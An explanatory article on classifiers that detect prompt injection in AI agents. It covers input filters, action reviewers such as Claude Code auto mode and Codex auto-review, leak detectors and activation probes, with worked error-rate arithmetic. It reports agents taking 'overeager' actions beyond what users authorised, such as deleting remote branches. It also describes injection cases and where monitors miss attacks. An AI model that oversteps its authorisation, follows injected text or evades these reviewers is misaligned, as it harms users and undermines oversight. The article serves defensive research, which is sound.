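# Prompt-injection classifiers at the input, output and activation levels, and how far they reduce attack success

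## Prompt injection, and what a classifier's score means

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker places text in the model's input to make the model do something its user or operator did not ask for. This is possible because the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task involves all reach the model in one stream of text. Current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data in that stream, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

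Many products use classifiers to defend against prompt injection. A classifier here is a model that scores how likely an item, such as an email or an action the main model proposes, is to be an attack or the result of one. When the score is high, the product blocks the item or sends it for a closer check. Developers and researchers publish figures on how well this works, but they measure different things. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks does not necessarily cut the number of successful attacks by 95%.

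Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's message about a new delivery date. The message also contains a line asking any AI system that reads it to create an event named "Pancake day" in the reader's calendar. The user asked only for a summary, so if the assistant creates the event, the injection has succeeded. This event would be harmless, but the same method can cause harm. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) describes a case in which a single email made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything.

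### Origins, and the difference from jailbreaking

Prompt injection got its name in 2022. The company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI, the developer of the language model GPT-3, on 3 May 2022 and made the report public in September, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The programmer Simon Willison spread the name through his post *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He wrote it a day after Riley Goodside showed that a text submitted for translation could make GPT-3 return a phrase of Goodside's choosing instead of translating it. Willison (2025) credited the term to a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had used it four months before Willison's 2022 post.

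Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. A vulnerable website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database then runs part of that text as a command. Programmers solved the problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how these models are built. David C explains that this is because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and has no separate place to put data. No known defence stops every attack, so developers have turned to methods that make attacks less likely to succeed, including classifiers.

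In the 2022 examples, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider with no access to the victim's session could also influence a model, by placing text in material the model would later retrieve. They named this attack indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. The outcomes they list include data theft, fraud, false summaries and an assistant that stops working. The supplier's email is an example of indirect prompt injection, because the injected text arrives in content that the model reads for its task.

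NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who attacks. In a direct injection, the system's main user enters text that works against the instructions of whoever built the application. In an indirect injection, the attacker is a third party, and the main user is often the person harmed. Test results for the same model can differ quite a lot between the two. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks made directly through chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and outside content.

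Jailbreaking means getting a model to break its own rules, such as by producing material that its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this "prompt injection". On his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text, whereas jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters. (NIST's definition is slightly different and counts a jailbreak as one kind of attack by the main user.) The distinction matters for classifiers because a jailbreak filter can search for dangerous subject matter, but a prompt injection may contain none. Adding an event to a calendar is harmless, and the request in the supplier's email is an attack only because the user never made it.

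### One turn of an agent's loop

The email assistant is an agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools and reading what they return. NIST describes this as a loop in which the model's output triggers an action and the result goes back into the model's input. One turn of the loop with the supplier's email runs as follows.

1. The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a list of tools. It produces a tool call, which is a request to open the message.
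2. The software around the model runs the call and gets back a tool result, here the full text of the email with the line about Pancake day in it. An input-level classifier can score this text before the model acts on it.
3. The tool result joins the model's input. While processing it, the model computes large sets of numbers in each of its layers, known as activations. An activation probe, which is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of text, can score them.
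4. The model produces either an answer for the user or another tool call, in this case perhaps one that creates the calendar event. An output-level classifier can score the answer or the call before it takes effect.
5. If nothing has intervened, the software runs the call, and its result begins the next turn.

At step 2, a classifier has the suspicious line but no evidence of whether the model will follow it. By step 4, the model has proposed a specific action, and a calendar entry fits badly with a request for a summary. But if an injection only slanted the wording of the summary, there would be no odd tool call to detect.

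Products also respond differently to a high score. In its browser agent, Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the input of its Claude model, and steers the model's behaviour when a classifier detects an attack. Kale and Vishwanath describe a layered design in which a fast filter scores every tool result and sends only the ones it flags to a slower second check, such as another language model that reads the conversation. The fast filter doesn't block anything itself, so a false alarm leads to one extra check rather than a failed task.

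### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The operator sets a threshold, and the system treats any item with a higher score as an attack. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raise either, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

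Harmless text can be hard to tell from an attack. Kale and Vishwanath count text as an injection when it asks the agent for something other than what the user requested. By that rule, a line asking people to bring a laptop to a meeting is not an injection because it addresses a human reader, even though it resembles an injection. Such lines are common in ordinary emails and documents.

Researchers often report a third number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless items score 0.7 and 0.2, the attack scores higher in three of the four possible attack-harmless pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Halving all four scores leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but a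 system with its threshold at 0.5, which used to flag both attacks and one harmless item, now flags nothing. A good AUROC therefore shows that a useful threshold may exist, but the operator still has to find it. One common way is to choose the threshold that flags a fixed share of normal traffic, such as 1%.

False alarms matter most to users when the system blocks whatever it flags. Benign utility measures this effect as the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when nobody is attacking it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports benign utility alongside its security measures. It tests agents in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications, on tasks that take up to 18 tool calls. If a classifier has a 1% false-positive rate on each tool result, and false alarms are independent, about 17% of harmless 18-call tasks would trigger at least one alarm.

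### Attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. AgentDojo pairs each user task with an attacker's goal, runs the agent, and then uses ordinary code to check whether that goal was achieved (in the running example, whether the calendar contains the event). Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

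Per-attempt ASR is the share of all tries that succeed, while per-scenario ASR is the share of test situations in which at least one try succeeds. In the browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that VentureBeat describes, attackers had ten tries in each of 129 web environments, or 1,290 tries in all. If 129 of those tries had succeeded, the per-attempt ASR would be 10%. The per-scenario ASR would be 100% if there were one success in every environment, but only about 10% if the successes were concentrated in as few environments as possible.

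Real results tend to lie in between. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes attack success rates against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1% for a single attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the second figure would be about 38%. The gap suggests that some situations are much easier to attack than others. It also means that nobody can convert one kind of ASR into the other by arithmetic alone, so it is a mistake to compare a per-attempt figure for one product with a per-scenario figure for another.

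Neither kind of ASR can be calculated from the detection rate, because an attack that the classifier flags might have failed anyway, and one that it misses might have no effect on the model. With the attack format that Kale and Vishwanath built their tests on, the agents carried out the attacker's task in only 9–30% of runs, depending on the model. Their labels record whether the agent had read injected text, not whether it acted on it. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that a less capable model often fails at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked, so a low ASR can simply mean that the agent is not very capable.

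For a system that blocks everything it flags, the relation is:

ASR with classifier = share of attacks missed × share of missed attacks that succeed

Suppose 1,000 attacks reach an agent with no classifier and 200 succeed, an ASR of 20%. A classifier that detects 95% of the attacks would let 50 through. If those 50 succeed at the same 20% rate, there are 10 successes and the ASR falls to 1%. But the ASR could be as low as zero if none of the 50 succeed, or as high as 5% if they all do. The same detection rate could therefore reduce successful attacks by anywhere from 75% to 100%.

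Where a real system falls in that range depends on which attacks the classifier misses. Kale and Vishwanath found a fairly favourable pattern when they tested their probe in applications it had not been trained on. For four of six models, the attacks the probe missed succeeded against the agent far less often than the ones it caught. But their attacks were fixed in advance. An adaptive attacker revises attacks after seeing how the defended system responds, searching for ones that both escape the classifier and work on the agent.

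### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so most tool results that score high enough to be flagged may be harmless. If 0.1% of 1,000,000 tool results carry an attack, a classifier with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless results. Only about 9% of the flagged results are attacks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
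|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacks | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, about 9%, are real attacks. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of harmless items, but there are 999 harmless items for every attack.

The same arithmetic applies to a single score. Developers often train classifiers on data in which attacks are common, or weight the two classes equally, as Kale and Vishwanath did for their probe. A score of 0.9 from such a classifier might correctly mean a 90% chance of attack, or odds of 9 to 1, when half the items are attacks. In traffic where one item in 1,000 is an attack, the same score would mean odds of 9 to 999, or a chance of just under 1%.

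Any claim about the burden of false alarms therefore depends heavily on how often attacks occur. Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool results contain an attack, which they note is above estimates for web pages and close to an estimate for résumés. At that rate, the classifier in the table would raise 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half would be real. If only 0.1% of tool results contained an attack, keeping that proportion would require a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, and the higher threshold needed for that would usually let more attacks through.

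A second check can handle the 10,940 alarms in the table. At one second each, they take about three hours per million tool results. A badly chosen threshold can produce far more alarms. At the default threshold of 0.5, a probe that Kale and Vishwanath trained in the standard way sent a median of 315,000 tool results per million to the second check in applications it had seen during training, which would take about 88 hours. Their own version, whose training data included closely matched harmless examples, sent 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

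## Classifiers that read text, before and after the model acts

Most deployed defences against prompt injection work on text, according to Chauhan and Revankar's *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026). Some screen the main model's input, and others check its output.

### From a passage to a probability

Many input-level classifiers are small language models that a developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to detect prompt injections. Meta built its Prompt Guard 2 classifiers by fine-tuning versions of DeBERTa, an open model from Microsoft, and the security company Protect AI built its detectors the same way. Such a classifier would process the supplier's email as follows.

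1. A tokenizer splits the email into tokens and looks up each one's number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. The encoder, which is the main body of the network, represents each token as a list of several hundred numbers. Layer by layer, it updates each token's list using the lists of the other tokens. By the last layer, the numbers for "create" in "create an event" differ from those for "create" in "we create packaging".
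3. A final layer takes the numbers for a special token at the start of the text, which by now carry information about the whole passage. It multiplies them by learned weights and adds up the results to get one raw score for "malicious" and one for "benign".
4. The sigmoid function turns the difference between the raw scores, z, into a probability: 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the raw scores are 2.5 for malicious and −1.0 for benign, z is 3.5 and the probability is about 0.97. If they are equal, it is 0.5.
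5. The system compares the probability with its threshold.

The developer trains the classifier on labeled passages, adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. An attack that scores 0.97 adds 0.03 to the loss, while one that scores 0.10 adds 2.3. The classifier learns whatever separates the attacks from the harmless examples, even if it has nothing to do with injection, so the choice of harmless examples matters as much as the choice of attacks.

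Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on open datasets of web text, user prompts and known attacks, plus synthetic injections and material from its own attempts to break earlier versions. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model's technical description, Meta also added a penalty to the loss for extreme raw scores on harmless prompts, to stop the classifier from overfitting to its harmless training examples and misjudging unfamiliar text. On Meta's private English test, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 21.2% for Prompt Guard 1 to 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, while the AUROC barely moved, from 0.987 to 0.998. Meta attributes most of the gain in detection rate to the new loss. The test covered direct jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well the model finds instructions inside emails or web pages.

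Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler classifier in *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*. They counted the words in each prompt, gave rarer words more weight, and fitted a linear classifier to these weighted counts. It caught 96.5% of attacks in held-out data but flagged 13% of harmless prompts. Their collection contained 18,701 jailbreaks and only 2,100 prompt injections, so this result is mostly about jailbreaks too.

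### What the classifier counts as an attack

Prompt Guard 2 labels a text malicious if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. Prompt Guard 1 had a separate label for text that might cause a model to follow unintended instructions. Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful.

The line about Pancake day shows the drawback of this choice. It contains a request for an AI system to create an event, but no instruction to disregard anything. Under Meta's definition it could well be benign. Under Kale and Vishwanath's definition it is an injection, because the user asked for something else. A classifier that reads only the email can't apply that definition, because the email doesn't contain the user's request. It can only look for text that resembles known attacks. Meta describes the Prompt Guard 2 models as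 detectors of "explicit, known attack patterns" and advises developers to fine-tune them on data from their own application.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for English prompt injections that does not cover jailbreaks. Protect AI advises against running it on system prompts (the operator's instructions) because it raises false alarms there. These false alarms make sense, since an operator's instructions to a model look rather like an attacker's.

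### Texts that are too long

Prompt Guard 2 can read up to 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words of English. For longer inputs, Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel. Protect AI's sample code instead cuts the text off at 512 tokens, so a developer who copied it unchanged would screen only the beginning of a long email.

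Splitting a text into segments can hide an injection, because if a boundary falls in the middle of it, neither half may look suspicious. Rao and colleagues use overlapping segments in one part of their system, and block the whole prompt if a classifier flags any of them. But every extra segment adds another chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-positive rate per segment and independent errors, a harmless document of ten segments has a 9.6% chance of triggering a false alarm. To get a 1% rate for the whole document, an operator would need a rate of roughly 0.1% per segment.

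Longer texts also take more computing. On a data-centre GPU, Meta measured 92 milliseconds per 512 tokens for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 19 milliseconds for the smaller one. In the same test of detection, the larger model caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one caught 88.7%.

### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

Protect AI reports that its detector found 99.74% of the attacks among 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on, that 91.59% of the prompts it flagged were attacks, and that 95.25% of all its decisions were correct. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 9%, which is far too high for a product that blocks what it flags.

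*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector designed for the low false-positive rates that products need. The paper divides traffic into two kinds. In conversational data, a person types directly to a chatbot, and the paper treats all of this data as free of injections because users are unlikely to attack themselves. In application data, a program combines its own prompt with outside text, which may contain an attack. A company that screens all requests to its model sees both kinds and must avoid flagging the huge volume of ordinary chat.

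The researchers trained on 20,000 English examples, about half of them attacks, and tested on about 24,000 examples from other datasets. They built many of the attacks by applying published methods to harmless samples, and used different linking phrases in training and testing so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising the phrases. Their main model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, fine-tuned to answer 1 for an injection and 0 otherwise.

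They then chose a target false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and searched for a threshold that came close to it, instead of using the default of 0.5. They did the same for existing detectors, including InjecGuard, an academic model designed to raise fewer false alarms.

| Detector | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |
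| PromptShield, DeBERTa (184 million) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |

InjecGuard, Protect AI's detector and the smaller PromptShield model share the same DeBERTa base, so the gaps between them come from training rather than size. Larger size also helps, but less consistently. Google's 223-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model detected 70.7% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, more than the 751-million-parameter FLAN-T5 model (55.6%) or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model (67.3%). More training data also helped the main model, which reached only 62.0% when trained on 1,000 examples.

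The lower false-positive rate makes a large difference when attacks are rare. If one item in 1,000 is an attack, PromptShield at a 1% false-positive rate would raise 948 true alarms and 9,990 false ones per million items. At 0.1%, it would raise 653 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about 40% of alarms would be real instead of 9%. It would also miss 295 more attacks.

The comparison probably makes PromptShield look better than it is. Its training and test attacks came partly from the same methods, though the underlying texts and phrases differed, while the competing detectors were trained on other datasets. Jacob and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, and write that they should have used a separate validation set. An operator who sets a threshold on past traffic can't be sure the false-positive rate will be the same on future traffic. The benchmark also leaves out tool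 calls and longer conversations, so it doesn't test the detector inside an agent.

Prompt Guard 1's measured detection rate depends heavily on the test data. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the same classifier detected 71% of attacks in Meta's original evaluation, 21.2% in Meta's later private test and 12.8% in PromptShield's test.

### Asking a language model to judge

Instead of training a classifier, a developer can also prompt a general language model to check whether a text contains an injection. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections*, a guide for developers, recommends this for tool results. The application runs the tool, sends the raw output to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and passes the content to the main model only if the small model reports no injection attempt. The small model has to answer in a fixed format so that ordinary code can act on the answer.

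*CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) splits detection among three model calls to improve on a single prompted detector. A "defence attorney" argues that the text is harmless, a "prosecution attorney" argues that it is an injection, and a "judge" reads both arguments and decides. Wu and Maslowski tested it with three small models that can run on a local computer. They used 5,000 attacks sampled from LLMail-Inject, a public contest on email assistants, and 330 harmless prompts from NotInject that contain words common in attacks.

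| Model | Attacks detected, single detector | Attacks detected, CourtGuard | Harmless prompts flagged, single detector | Harmless prompts flagged, CourtGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 41.5% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.3 8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With Gemma and Llama, CourtGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed many more attacks, much as raising a detection threshold would do. Only Phi improved, and it started from a very low level. Wu and Maslowski conclude that the single detector is the better classifier overall. They suggest that making the judge consider both sides protects harmless prompts but makes the verdict depend more on how well a small model reasons.

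A prompted detector's yes-or-no verdict gives the operator no score to set a threshold on, so the false-positive rate depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. Running a prompted detector locally can take several seconds per text. Because the detector is also a language model reading the attacker's text, the attack might work on it too.

### What happens after a flag

Jacob and colleagues assume the system blocks a flagged request and returns a refusal. In Anthropic's guide, the system withholds only the flagged tool result, so the agent can carry on without it. If the alarm is false, the user of the email assistant doesn't get a summary of one message, but the agent may still finish the rest of the task.

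Other products let the model see the text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier scans tool results and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injection, telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and return to the user's request. For agents that operate a computer through screenshots, Anthropic runs classifiers that steer Claude to ask the user for confirmation before it acts. Google's Chrome browser uses a classifier to scan each page while the agent plans its next step, and stops the agent from acting on flagged pages (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Running the scan during planning means it need not add much delay.

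A warning makes false alarms cheap, but it also means that detecting an attack no longer guarantees stopping it. The attack success rate then has two parts:

ASR with warnings = (share missed × share of missed attacks that succeed) + (share flagged × share of flagged attacks that succeed despite the warning)

In the earlier example, the classifier detected and blocked 95% of attacks, and 20% of the missed attacks succeeded, so the ASR was 1%. If the system only warns the model and 4% of the flagged attacks still succeed, the ASR is 4.8% (1% + 3.8%). Most of the successful attacks would then be ones the classifier had detected.

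### Checking the proposed action

An output-level classifier can check whether the user would want an action, rather than whether some text is an attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the most detailed public account of such a system.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic was concerned that people stop reading them closely. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. Tools that only read or search run without a check, as do edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo later. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

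The classifier is a prompted language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic) that works in two stages. It first answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the same model gets the same material again, with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This limits the compute-intensive reasoning to the small share of actions that look risky. Anthropic published the error rates with and without the reasoning stage.

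| Actions tested | Error | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In 10,000 harmless calls, the fast stage would stop about 850 and the full system about 40. But the reasoning stage can only clear actions that the fast stage stopped, so it also lets some dangerous ones through.

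In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting remote branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

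None of these rates measures how often the classifier detects prompt injection. The overeager actions involved no attacker, and Anthropic generated the data-sending attempts to test whether the classifier recognises that kind of action. The rates are still relevant because injections often aim to steal data, and the classifier applies the same rules whatever led the agent to act.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system asks the user what to do. A false alarm therefore usually causes one retry.

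Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether the destination of a code upload is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work, after the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. A research vendor replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual.

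### What the reviewer gets to read

Anthropic's action classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the conversation. The software removes tool results because injected text arrives in them, and it removes the agent's explanations because a compromised or overeager agent could produce a persuasive argument for a bad action. For the email assistant, the classifier would receive the request for a summary and the call that creates a calendar event. It would not receive the email, so the email could not mislead it directly, but the mismatch between the request and the call would still be visible.

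When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, adding the agent's text and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Under the chosen design, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot distinguish a job the agent found in a search result from one it made up.

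When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the second agent gets its instructions from the first. A classifier that reads only instructions and actions would take anything in those instructions to be what the user wants. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the agent delegates it, and checks the second agent's actions again before it returns its results.

Chrome uses a similar separation. A model called the User Alignment Critic receives only metadata about each proposed action, not unfiltered web content, and vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model but says its job is simpler.

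OpenAI made the opposite choice on tool results. Its coding agent, Codex, normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can reach. When the agent wants to go beyond those limits, a second agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer reads relevant tool results and the agent's visible updates, but not its hidden reasoning. Reading tool results lets the reviewer check where a file name or address came from, but risks exposing it to injected text. Meta went further in LlamaFirewall, the set of security tools that includes Prompt Guard 2. According to The Hacker News (2025), its Agent Alignment Checks inspect the agent's reasoning for signs that someone has hijacked its goal.

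*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests in a sample of internal traffic. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic injection cases in which the agent was about to run untrusted code, reveal a secret or upload data. With deletions and data tampering included, the injection figure falls to 90.2%, though the researchers say most of these misses were not serious enough to block. In red-teaming, attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

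These results don't show whether a reviewer should read tool results. OpenAI and Anthropic used different models and test cases, and only OpenAI reported how well its reviewer alone handled injections. No injection attack succeeded in an outside evaluation of Anthropic's auto mode, but that result is for the whole system, including the scan of tool results and the main model's own resistance. Anthropic's comparison of designs is more direct evidence, but it measured overeager actions, which involved no text written by an attacker.

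### Looking for leaked secrets

Some output-level checks look only for leaked secrets, such as a password or an access key in the agent's context. The simplest check scans each answer for an exact match, so it fails when the secret appears in an altered form. In Chauhan and Revankar's tests, exact matching had an AUROC of 0.73, while a comparison based on meaning had 0.90.

Chauhan and Revankar also planted decoys. A honeytoken is a fake credential that has no legitimate use, so its appearance in an answer is strong evidence of a leak. If a context contains m real credentials and k decoys, and an attacker who can't tell them apart extracts one at random, then:

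chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − miss rate for a leaked decoy)

With one real key, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance of detecting the attack is 79%. If something in the context reveals which key is real, the attacker can avoid the decoys and the chance of detection drops towards zero. On a mix of public attack benchmarks, the decoy detector caught 30% of attacks with no false alarms.

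A secret can also leak a little at a time, so that no single answer looks suspicious. Chauhan and Revankar trained a model to estimate how many bits of information about the secret each answer reveals. Their system adds up these estimates over the conversation and blocks the answer when the total reaches a budget, here 10 bits. In 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, this method caught 90% of the slow leaks. A general safety classifier that judged each turn separately caught 12%, and exact matching caught none. The estimate for one turn cannot exceed about 4.1 bits, so the total needs at least three turns to reach the budget. The leaks the system missed were in conversations that ended early. The researchers call these results preliminary because they wrote the conversations themselves.

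The prototype checks only the agent's natural-language answers, not the contents of its tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot because agents mostly use credentials in tool calls. An email assistant that leaked a password, for example, would probably do so by sending a message, which is a tool call. The researchers recommend running the same checks on each call before the software executes it.

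### What each level can catch

An input-level classifier has to recognise an attack from its wording, and attackers can word the same request in endless ways. An output-level classifier checks the attack's effect instead, so it doesn't depend on the wording, but it works only if that effect looks wrong. It might miss a slanted summary, or an action that resembles what the user asked for.

Output-level checks also come late. By the time the agent proposes to send a file to an outsider, it has already read the injected text and opened the file, and it may have taken earlier steps that the classifier approved. Many steps never reach the classifier. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. Auto mode does not check edits inside the project, so it could miss an injection that put a flaw into the user's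 code. Designers accept this because reviewing every step would be slow and they expect the sandbox or a later code review to limit the damage.

Anthropic argues that the two levels are much stronger together, since an attack must get past the input scan and then produce an action that looks acceptable to a classifier that was never shown the attack. The size of the gain depends on how many attacks both miss. Chauhan and Revankar's benchmark gives a rough indication. An input filter alone caught 60% of attacks, and the decoy detector alone caught 30%. Together they caught 82%, more than the 72% expected if their misses were independent, so each tended to catch attacks that the other missed. The false-positive rate stayed at the input filter's 15% because the decoy detector added no false alarms.

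## Classifiers that read a model's activations

The language model behind the email assistant, like the DeBERTa classifiers, updates a list of numbers for each token at every layer. The model uses these numbers, called activations, to produce its next word, and the software then normally discards them. An activation probe turns some of them into a score before they are discarded.

In a chat model, each token's activations can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole input, including the operator's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email. A probe on the last token might therefore detect that the user never asked for a calendar event, which a classifier that receives only the email could not do.

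### How a linear probe works

The simplest design is the linear probe. The developer picks one layer and one token, and the list of numbers at that spot is the hidden state, h. In a model with 8 billion parameters it typically contains 4,096 numbers. The probe has one weight for each of them, in a list w, and one constant, b. It computes a raw score:

z = w·h + b

The term w·h is the sum of each number in h multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function then turns z into p, the probability of an attack, as in a text classifier.

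Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, h = (0.8, −1.2, 0.5), with weights w = (2, −1, 0.4) and b = −1. Then z = 1.6 + 1.2 + 0.2 − 1 = 2.0, and p is about 0.88.

The developer finds w and b by running the main model on labelled examples, saving the hidden states and minimising the same cross-entropy loss as for a text classifier. Training changes w and b but not the main model. Let y be 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless item. In the simplest form of training, each example changes w by −η(p − y)h and b by −η(p − y), where η is a small step size. If the example above was harmless, p − y is 0.88, and a step size of 0.1 lowers its raw score from 2.0 to about 1.7. If it was an attack, p − y is −0.12, so w and b barely change.

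The hidden states with z = 0 form a flat boundary between items the probe classifies as attacks and those it classifies as harmless. A linear probe can't bend this boundary, so it works only if the main model's processing has already separated attacks from harmless items. This is why a probe with 4,097 learned values can compete with a text classifier that has 184 million.

### Detecting exposure to an injection

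In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on agents running on eight open-weight models, which ranged from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The agents worked through AgentDojo tasks in 92 settings, each combining an application, a set of operator instructions and a type of attack.

For each agent turn, the researchers saved the hidden state just after the marker that opens the turn, when the model had processed the latest tool result but before it generated any of its response. They labelled the example positive if that tool result contained an injection, whatever the agent did next. For the email assistant, the turn after it opens the supplier's message would be positive even if the assistant ignored the line about Pancake day. If its next tool call returned a file with no injection,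 the following turn would be negative, even though the email would still be in the model's input.

The researchers trained each probe on eight settings. Their strictest test used 16 others that shared no application, operator instructions or attack type with the training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979 across the eight models, while random weights gave averages of 0.46 to 0.59. For GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model, training on one setting worked almost as well as training on eight (0.944 against 0.949). A probe for the smaller Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks without retraining.

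These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the layer that did best on the test data. The best layer ranged from layer 2 of 32 in one model to layer 38 of 78 in another, so an operator would have to use separate data to choose it. A high AUROC can also accompany a poor detection rate at 1% false positives, as it did for PromptShield's smaller text detector.

A probe can score highly at detecting attacks that the agent goes on to obey. Dong and colleagues had a language model revise injections until they compromised two of the agents, and probes reading the agents' hidden states still separated these attacks from harmless turns with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.992. The revisions targeted the agents, though, and the researchers note that they did not test attacks optimised against the probe.

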